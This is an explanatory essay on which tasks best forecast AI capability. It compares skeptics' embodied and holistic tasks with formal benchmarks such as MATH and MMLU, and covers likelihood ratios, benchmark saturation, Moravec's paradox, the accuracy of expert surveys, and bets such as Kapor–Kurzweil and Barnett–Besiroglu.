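# Skeptics' tasks and benchmarks as predictors of what AI can do

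## Two kinds of task, and how a task can serve as a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a single task. Someone predicts whether a machine will do a particular thing by a particular year, and others treat the result as evidence about something larger, such as how much paid work AI will take over or whether it will shift the balance of power. People who doubt fast progress have tended to base their predictions on physical or open-ended tasks, while AI laboratories mostly report scores on formal tests. The two kinds of task can give very different impressions of how far AI has come, so it matters which has been the better predictor of what AI can do.

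A good example of a skeptic's task comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In 2022 Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and reliable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against that prediction and listed five things that AI would still not be able to do in 2029. One was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", which combines many abilities. Asked about household robots in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), Marcus named control of movement, understanding what people want, and planning how to do it safely.

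MATH is an example of the laboratories' kind of task. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues at Berkeley assembled its 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions and described them in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). In one problem, the system must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven. The system may write out its working, but it must put its final answer in a marked box. A program then compares that answer with the correct one, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, so grading requires no human judgment.

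MATH is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The kitchen task is a *skeptic-chosen task*, because someone who doubts fast progress named it as a thing AI will not do by a stated date. It is also an *embodied task*, because it requires acting on the physical world through a robot or vehicle, and a *holistic task*, because it is open-ended and people judge it as a whole, with no fixed scoring rule.

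### Chooser, body and scoring rule

Since the kitchen task has all three properties and MATH has none, comparing the two cannot show which property matters. If machines master MATH years before they can cook, the reason might be that robot hands are poor, that cooking has no answer key to practise against, or that skeptics are good at spotting hard problems. Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa, applies mainly to physical tasks. Tasks with less common combinations of the properties help distinguish these explanations.

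*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel where two of these tasks came up. Most of the prominent AI researchers on the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. A skeptic chose this task, and it is embodied, but scoring it is close to mechanical, since anyone can count broken plates.

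The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which a skeptic chose in this case but which are purely textual and scored by a fixed rule. Each schema contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), which Marcus co-wrote, explains that the designers meant the sentences to be easy for people and hard for machines. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a later history of the test, describes how machines eventually succeeded.

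Skeptics also choose holistic tasks that don't require a body. In a later bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus dropped the tasks that involve physical action and let judges decide the outcome. He dropped the physical tasks partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

Optimists and sponsors chose tasks of the remaining kinds. Musk, an enthusiast, chose an embodied, holistic task when he said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away. The US defence research agency DARPA also chose an embodied task when it held desert races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s, but it judged them by time over a set course. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, is holistic and needs no body. Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, was no skeptic about machines. Half a century later, the software entrepreneur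 Mitch Kapor chose the same test as a skeptic, betting the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass it by 2029. The chooser therefore depends on the prediction, unlike the scoring rule and the need for a body, which are properties of the task.

### What the tasks are supposed to predict

Tasks such as cooking and competition algebra matter here mainly as ways to predict two kinds of capability. *Economically relevant capability* is ability that shows up in paid work, revenue, prices or employment. It can be seen in the share of real freelance projects that an AI completes to a client's standard, what AI companies earn, the price of a taxi ride or a page of translation, and the number of people working in a given occupation. *Strategically relevant capability* is ability that shifts the balance of power or affects safety. Its measures include how much AI speeds up AI research, whether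 a system can break into a defended computer network unaided (and at what cost), and whether it answers scientific questions that specialists had not resolved.

AI can affect national security without affecting employment, and vice versa. A system that is very good at finding security flaws in software could change national security well before it changed employment, while a fleet of delivery robots could change employment first. A task that predicts one effect may therefore be useless for predicting the other.

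Observable measures matter because forecasts of broader outcomes are unstable. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 352 machine-learning researchers. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but 121 years when asked about fully automating every *occupation*. The occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap, but the two outcomes are so similar that it is hard to trust either number.

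### Forecasting value and the likelihood ratio

The *forecasting value* of a task is how much learning its result should change one's probability of a later, more important outcome. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Write C for the claim that the important capability is coming and R for a result on the task:

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

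The left side is the odds on the claim after the result, and the first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the result should change them.

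Suppose someone gives a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that AI will be doing some large class of paid work within five years, and has two possible tests, a benchmark and a demanding holistic task. AI will very probably pass the benchmark if the capability is coming, but may well pass it even if it isn't. AI will probably fail the holistic task in either case, but will almost never pass it unless the capability is coming.

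| | Benchmark | Demanding holistic task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the capability is coming | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a pass if it is not | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 10 |
| Probability after a pass | 39% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Probability after a failure | 10% | 24% |

Passing the benchmark multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 30% to only 39%, while failing it lowers the probability to 10%. Passing the holistic task raises the probability from 30% to 81%, while failing it lowers the probability only to 24%. So the benchmark is informative mainly when AI fails it, and the holistic task mainly when AI passes it. On these numbers, a laboratory that celebrates its benchmark score and a skeptic who points out that no robot has yet cooked dinner are both relying on the less informative result of their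 test.

Some medical tests are likewise good only for ruling a disease in, and others only for ruling it out. *Diagnosis*, a guide in the American Academy of Family Physicians' journal, describes the confusion that results when physicians expect tests to do both equally well. Its example is D-dimer, a blood test for suspected clots in the lung. The test is about 99% sensitive, meaning it misses about 1% of clots, so a low reading is reassuring, but a high reading is far from proof of a clot.

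Before the result is known, the two invented tests can be expected to shift opinion by similar amounts. In the example, AI has a 69% chance of passing the benchmark and an 11% chance of passing the holistic task. When the shift from each outcome is weighted by its probability, the average is about 13 percentage points for the benchmark and 11 for the holistic task. A measure that counts large shifts more heavily would favour the holistic task.

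In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight forecasters with strong track records how various events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then calculated the share of each forecaster's uncertainty that learning whether an event happened would remove on average, taking into account how likely the event was. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%, while the Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from eight people making very quick judgements about a remote catastrophe. A low score can also mean either that the forecasters felt sure of the result or that it would barely have changed their estimate. Still, the ranking suggests that a famous task isn't necessarily informative.

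The least certain number in any such calculation is the chance that a system passes without having the capability. Chess is the standard example of underestimating it. Yudkowsky argues that the main lesson of IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997 was that narrow methods suffice for chess, though some people had thought that beating the world champion would require progress towards general intelligence. The impressive tasks that AI passes first, including skeptics' tasks, will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. If the true chance of such a pass on the holistic task in the table were 0.15 instead of 0.03, a pass would raise the probability of the capability from 30% to only 46%.

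### Saturation

Benchmarks also lose most of their value as forecasts once they reach *saturation*, when leading systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The systems then pass whether or not further progress is coming, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1 and another high score is almost no evidence about the future.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, such as all at 30%, they call it stagnated. To measure how distinguishable the systems are, their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its statistical uncertainty to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which runs from 0 (well separated) to 1 (indistinguishable).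 On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best system scores 95%, for example, the index is about 0.91 if the fifth-best scores 94% and about 0.003 if it scores 85%.

Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more on the saturation index, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks that kept their test questions secret were no less saturated either, though the sample included only four of them. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and older ones tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age was weak on its own. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures how closely the top scores cluster, and some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

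Laboratories tend to stop reporting scores on a test once those scores no longer make a model look good or set it apart. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and scores are similarly high on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on either. A missing score is weak evidence of saturation, since a developer may also skip a test because of cost or marketing. When reporting stops, forecasters are left with a record that breaks off and a new, harder benchmark on which scores start low.

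### Lead time and resolvability

A result can have a high likelihood ratio and still come too late to be useful as a forecast. *Lead time* is the interval between the result on a task and the outcome it predicts. If the two arrive together, the result gives no warning. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni made this objection to the Turing test in an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why AI doctors could signal the arrival of superintelligent robots* (2020). He was looking for early warning signs, and held that a machine passing the Turing test would show that human-level AI had already arrived.

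Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find earlier signs. Experts list the milestones on the way to some outcome, map which depend on which, and watch the ones that many others depend on. Such milestones, for instance a system learning more from the same amount of data, can look dull to outsiders.

Tasks with a high likelihood ratio often give little lead time. A robot that could cook competently in any kitchen would be more or less ready to sell as a domestic worker, so a pass would be strong evidence about paid housework but would leave cooks and cleaners little time to prepare. AI can pass easier and more artificial tests years earlier, but those passes are weaker evidence. Lead time also depends on the outcome being forecast. A cooking robot might give fair warning of changes in the restaurant trade but arrive long after AI had learned to attack computer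 networks.

The other requirement is *resolvability*, which means that people must be able to agree on whether the task was done. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress" in understanding how AI systems work by 2030, which nobody can settle until someone defines "major." Benchmarks are easy to resolve because a fixed rule determines the score, but the score may not show whether a model has the ability being tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports dropping four benchmarks from its analysis because their scores depended more on whether models put their answers in the required format than on whether they could do the problems.

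Holistic tasks leave more room for dispute. The task of working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, for example, leaves open how bad a meal can be and how many kitchens the system must work in. Marcus's offer to Musk was also open to dispute. Musk would win if AI beat at least three of the five predictions. In June 2024, two years after the offer, Marcus clarified that a single system would have to do all three. Under the original wording, Musk could have argued that three unrelated programs were enough to win.

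## Moravec's paradox as a rule for predicting AI

The best-known reason to expect machines to master algebra before cooking comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. The contrast had surprised the field early on. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

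Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for about a billion years, so people do them very well and without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people find it hard because they are still bad at it, not because it is intrinsically difficult. If so, how hard a task feels is a poor indicator of how much computation it needs.

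He also estimated how much computation the whole brain needs. He started from the retina, because engineers had written vision programs that did roughly the same job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

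In *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the brain. A decade later he scaled it up by volume instead and got 100 trillion. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice of scaling method changed the estimate tenfold, so it was never precise.

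The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time or early. *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Virginia Tech reached the supercomputer figure by 2004, with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Graphics cards selling for less than $1,000 passed the same mark in 2017. But Moravec also expected abilities to follow the hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. In 1988 he had imagined that the robots of about 2038 would reason far better than people, and would see and move about as well as people do. Reasoning has improved enormously, but household robots still lack many of a small child's skills, so they evidently needed more than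 cheap computing.

### Three later versions of the rule

The paradox is too loose to serve as a forecasting rule. Communication is an old skill, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Later writers have proposed more exact accounts of what makes a task hard for AI, and these accounts lead to different predictions about which tasks AI will be able to do first.

Erdil (2024) added a condition to the evolutionary explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Erdil argued that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and was also valuable enough for survival and reproduction that selection kept improving it. Selection did little to improve communication, because communicating well brought little advantage while other members of the species communicated badly.

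Erdil argued that the human genome, which holds about 400 megabytes, is too small to individually specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the brain's layout, some instincts and the way the brain learns. Leading AI systems already used at least as much computation as a brain does by the age of 30, and much more data. Erdil concluded that where people still do better, the brain must have better learning algorithms, and that the best of these should serve the skills under the strongest selection pressure.

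From this, Erdil predicted the order in which work would be automated. The abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research) would come relatively early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. Teachers and pharmacists work in person but need little dexterity, so they don't belong in the later group. As a rough way to spot the early tasks, Erdil suggested looking for large differences between the best people and the median person after equal training. For example, some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, whereas nobody is ten times as good at walking as the average adult.

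In the data version of the rule, AI acquires a skill late if nobody has recorded it, whether the skill evolved long ago or is modern. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and much of this untold knowledge is about using the body. Millions of web pages explain algebra, but hardly anyone has written down how firmly to grip a wet plate. The practical difference from Erdil's account is that a company can pay to fix the problem, by hiring people to guide robots from a distance (*teleoperation*) and training on recordings of what they do.

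According to the verification version, AI progresses fastest on tasks whose results can be checked cheaply and reliably. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which ones it won. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and uses the scores it receives to improve. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists the cost of this feedback among the factors that determine how hard a task is to automate. The verification version therefore predicts faster progress on proofs and computer code, which a program can check, than on legal arguments and novels, which need a human reader.

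None of these accounts comes with a list of dates, but applying each one strictly to a few tasks shows where they part.

| Task | Evolution version | Data version | Verification version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove new theorems | Early | Later than school mathematics | Early |
| Write a good novel | Early | Early | Late |
| Manage a company | Early, in part | Late | Late |
| Run on two legs | Late | Early, if simulation supplies the practice | Early |
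| Fold laundry | Late | Late, until someone records it | In between, since each try is slow |

The three versions of the paradox give nearly the same predictions for proving theorems and doing laundry, the sort of tasks people usually cite to support it. Novel writing, management and running would be more useful test cases for a forecaster. Erdil bases his own forecasts on both evolution and the availability of data, and he expected a shortage of data to slow AI's progress in management.

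### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the rule altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he pointed out that nobody had tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other, but choosing the sample is difficult.

Narayanan divides tasks into four quadrants by how hard they are for people and for AI. Some are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve thousands of these without anyone remarking on it. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Researchers talk about the other two quadrants. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as playing soccer, make good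 research goals, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as searching the web, make good products. Anyone who looks only at those two quadrants will find a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each quadrant, so that difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only ten from each of the other two quadrants, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is about −0.82 among the tasks they discuss.

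This is a good argument against the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is a weaker argument against using the paradox to forecast, because forecasters don't need predictions about tasks that programmers solved long ago. Tasks that are hard for both people and machines are the bigger problem. Someone who took "hard for people, easy for machines" literally would expect AI to beat the stock market about as soon as it beat grandmasters at chess, and the rule gives no way to tell which hard tasks are exceptions.

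Narayanan gives the example of computer vision, which people cited for decades as something that toddlers can do and computers can't. Then, around 2012 and 2013, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects, once researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas behind this advance dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. The paradox did not predict the change, and people stopped citing vision as an example of it. Narayanan concludes that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics, and that people who rely on the paradox to rule one out are taking false comfort.

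Narayanan also disputes the other half of the claim, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well when the rules are complete, as in chess, but fail on messier problems. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which people find easy and machines find hard. In January 2026 Narayanan considered AI reasoning that could replace human expertise in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved". He suggested that the limits might come from a lack of ways to check answers or from gaps in human knowledge. For instance, AI could not quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if too little is known about medicine.

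Later results in 2026 counted against part of this view. AI settled several long-standing open problems in mathematics, including VP ≠ VNP, a question from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Narayanan could fairly answer that mathematics is closer to chess than to law, because a program can check a proof. Medicine is a better test. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described an experiment in which its system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Evidently, better reasoning could improve diagnosis considerably even with existing medical knowledge. However,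 the cases had known answers and involved no real patients.

The evidence supports him better on the gap between checkable and open-ended work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its best model completed 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. That is far more than a year earlier, but the model still fell short on more than half, while AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. In January he was too pessimistic about reasoning itself, but he was right that the ease of reasoning depends heavily on the setting, which is not part of Moravec's rule.

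### What AI researchers expected

The closest thing to a test of the paradox is a series of surveys that asked AI researchers to predict when AI would be able to do particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 survey with 352 respondents. Besides the two broad questions that Yudkowsky cited, it asked about 32 tasks, and between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. AI Impacts, the group behind the series, repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks.

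The table shows ten tasks from the 2016 list. Each forecast is the year by which the pooled answers gave an even chance of success. Outcomes up to February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who judged whether AI had publicly achieved each of the 32 tasks.

| Task | Kind | 2016 forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Formal | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
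| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | Formal | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write clean Python for simple algorithms | Formal | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Formal | 2050 | Done by November 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | Formal | 2059 | Largely done in 2026 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Perception | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
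| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | Physical | 2022 | Late; robots fold clothes, but slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Physical | 2024 | Late; no well-known success |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | Physical | 2028 | Pace reached in April 2026 |
| Write a novel good enough for the bestseller list | Holistic | 2049 | Unsettled |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human scored 90. The survey's theorem task required AI to choose what to prove as well as prove it, and the 2026 results are much stronger evidence that AI can do the proving than the choosing. The company Physical Intelligence and others have robots that fold clothes, but in demonstrations they have been slower than a shop employee. A robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor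 finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, against a human record of about 57 minutes. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, also faster than the human record.

In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam contestants and 37 years before it produced publishable theorems. Moravec's paradox implies the opposite order, which proved correct. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late and the theorem forecast about 33, while the laundry forecast was at least four years too early. Whatever its faults as a law, the paradox would have improved the experts' forecasts of how soon AI would do physical tasks compared with intellectual ones.

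The experts did not correct this order as AI improved. In 2023 they still put publishable theorems 22 years away and a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty 27 years away, but laundry less than ten. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. Perhaps people who find their own work difficult assume it will also be difficult for machines.

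The wording of the questions cannot explain this. Wording does matter a good deal in these surveys. In 2023, the expected wait for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years when respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. But Levermore used only the answers that gave dates, and their median was 5.5 years for laundry and 35 for the Putnam. Enthusiasm among the respondents cannot explain this either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, but that bias would have made the mathematics forecasts too early, and they were decades too late.

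Other rows fit the paradox poorly. Transcribing speech in a noisy room is a perceptual task that people find easy, yet AI managed it ahead of schedule. Running is among the oldest animal skills, and robots also managed it early. The data and verification versions explain both cases better than evolution does. Recorded speech is plentiful, and a transcript is easy to check against the recording. Two-legged robots can practise running in simulation, where falls do no damage and speed is easy to score, but cloth is much harder to simulate. StarCraft counts against all three versions, since it is a recent skill, has plenty of recorded games and always produces a clear winner. DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the top league in 2019, after which the company largely moved on. That supports Narayanan's point that results depend partly on what researchers find worth working on.

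Levermore's scoring also shows that an early check on forecasts can mislead. By his count, AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, close to the nine or so that the experts' probabilities implied. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggested that the experts had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. He noticed that progress in text and coding was ahead of the forecasts, while robotics and games were behind. But the mathematics forecasts were too distant to hurt the score yet. Levermore had warned that accuracy on near-term questions might not carry over to long-term ones, and it did not carry over in mathematics.

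Ten tasks are a small sample, and the survey's designers picked them because they were interesting, so Narayanan's objection still applies. Part of the error was also more general, since forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress across the board. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress, and professional-grade forecasters even less. But general pessimism can't explain the forecast for laundry, where the experts were too optimistic.

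### Does intelligence need a body?

Moravec's claim is about the order in which machines gain abilities. Some skeptics go further and argue that a machine without a body cannot have human-level intelligence, however well it reasons. If they are right, robots' failures at kitchen tasks are evidence about AI in general, not only about robots.

Mitch Kapor relied on this argument when he bet against Ray Kurzweil in 2002. In the essay he published with the bet, Kapor wrote that people are embodied creatures whose perception, emotions and interactions with their surroundings shape what they can think. A computer has no sense organs or feelings, and he did not believe it could make up for them by reading, because much of human experience is never written down. He therefore expected a judge who asked about ordinary life to identify the machine. Kurzweil had reasoned much as Moravec did. In 1999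 he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used the falling price of hardware to predict human-level AI in 2029.

They agreed on a demanding form of the Turing test. Each of three judges holds a two-hour text interview with the machine and with each of three people. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human and rank at least as human as most of the real people. The loser gives $10,000 to a charity that the winner chooses.

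Machines have already passed shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 had never smelled coffee or stubbed a toe, but learning from text by people who had was enough for it to pass as human in a five-minute chat.

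That result undermines Kapor's claim that reading is no substitute for experience, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks. GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when instructed to play a particular kind of person, and its rate fell to 36% without those instructions. GPT-4o, which also had no persona, scored 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost anything useful, so success in a short Turing test must depend largely on conversational style. A prepared judge with two hours would have much more time to probe for the gaps Kapor had in mind, and the bet remains open until 2029.

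The test came too late to be useful as an economic forecast, because hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots when Jones and Bergen published their result. It was also almost no help in predicting physical work, since a system can convincingly describe how to crack an egg without being able to pick one up.

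## A 2022 bet that put benchmarks, a dish-washing robot and a car on one list

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2022, covered seven events, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil's bet covered a single test. A post on the forum LessWrong had given a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, who study the pace of AI progress, thought this was strongly overstated. They offered even odds that no more than one of the seven events would occur by 1 January 2026, so they would lose if two or more did.

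The list is useful because the same skeptics chose every item on the same day. Three items are benchmarks, one is a mathematics contest, two are physical tasks, and one measures the size of a training run. Even the robot and the car had numerical thresholds, so no item relied on a holistic judgment. If AI met the text-based items before the physical ones, that can't be because a different kind of person chose them or because the physical ones had no scoring rule.

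| Event | On 1 January 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% on every MMLU task | Disputed; the average passed in March 2023, but probably not every task | Still disputed |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or one worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Disputed; the first half not met, the second arguable | First half not met, second probably met |
| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met, September 2024 | Met |
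| Above 80% on competition problems in APPS | Not met on published scores | Not met on published scores |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met, July 2025 | Met |
| A robot that washes dishes and stacks them in a cabinet without breakage, in less than 120% of a person's time | Not met | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met | Not met |

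### Strict resolution

On a strict reading, only two of the seven events had clearly occurred by the deadline. Those two were just enough to lose the bet, and the second came less than six months before the deadline. People often remember the bet as one in which AI passed the benchmarks but not the physical tests, which is a fair description of what AI could do but not of the strict result.

The MATH condition is the easiest to settle. OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH-500 in September 2024. The bet excluded systems that had trained on the test questions, and one reader later pointed to a paper claiming this had happened. Another replied that the paper used problems with changed numbers, which can make them harder for anyone, and included no human results on the new versions.

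The bet took its criteria for the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano required an AI built before the contest to win gold within the contest's time limits. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points in July 2025, enough for gold, according to the announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true. A year later several systems had perfect scores, as *hurtling through 2026* notes.

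MMLU is harder to settle. OpenAI reported an average of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports 82.4% from its own run of all 57 subjects. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) gives averages of 92.2% for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. These averages are all above 80%, but the bet required more than 80% on every subject, and errors in the virology questions made that almost impossible. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 virology questions and found errors in 57. In about a third, the official answer was wrong. The best of ten leading models scored about 60% on virology, but 93% on the questions without errors. A system that knows virology could hardly reach 80% without memorising the answer key, and the bet's rule on contamination would then disqualify it.

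Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced APPS, a set of programming problems, in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. The bet counted only programs that passed every test case on the first attempt. The best competition-level score in Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS* is 34.8%, from November 2024, and another tracker, Wizwand, lists 38%. These scores understate how well AI does at competitive programming. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025, as Willison reported, and two models score 100% on olympiad programming problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). Researchers had largely moved on from APPS to newer tests, and *AdverMCTS* (2026), which still uses it, runs only 100 problems at each difficulty level.

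The two halves of the training condition were very unequal. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and rented for roughly $3 an hour from the big cloud companies in late 2025. At that price, $1 billion buys about

$$\frac{10^9}{3} \times 3600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 5 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations,}$$

or one two-thousandth of 10³⁰. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 near that size, which is why the $1 billion half was arguable at the deadline. Developers seldom publish their costs, so nobody can settle it exactly. The other half was nowhere near. In June 2026 traders on a prediction market about *what will happen in 2026 related to* AI were still waiting to learn whether any run would pass 5 × 10²⁷.

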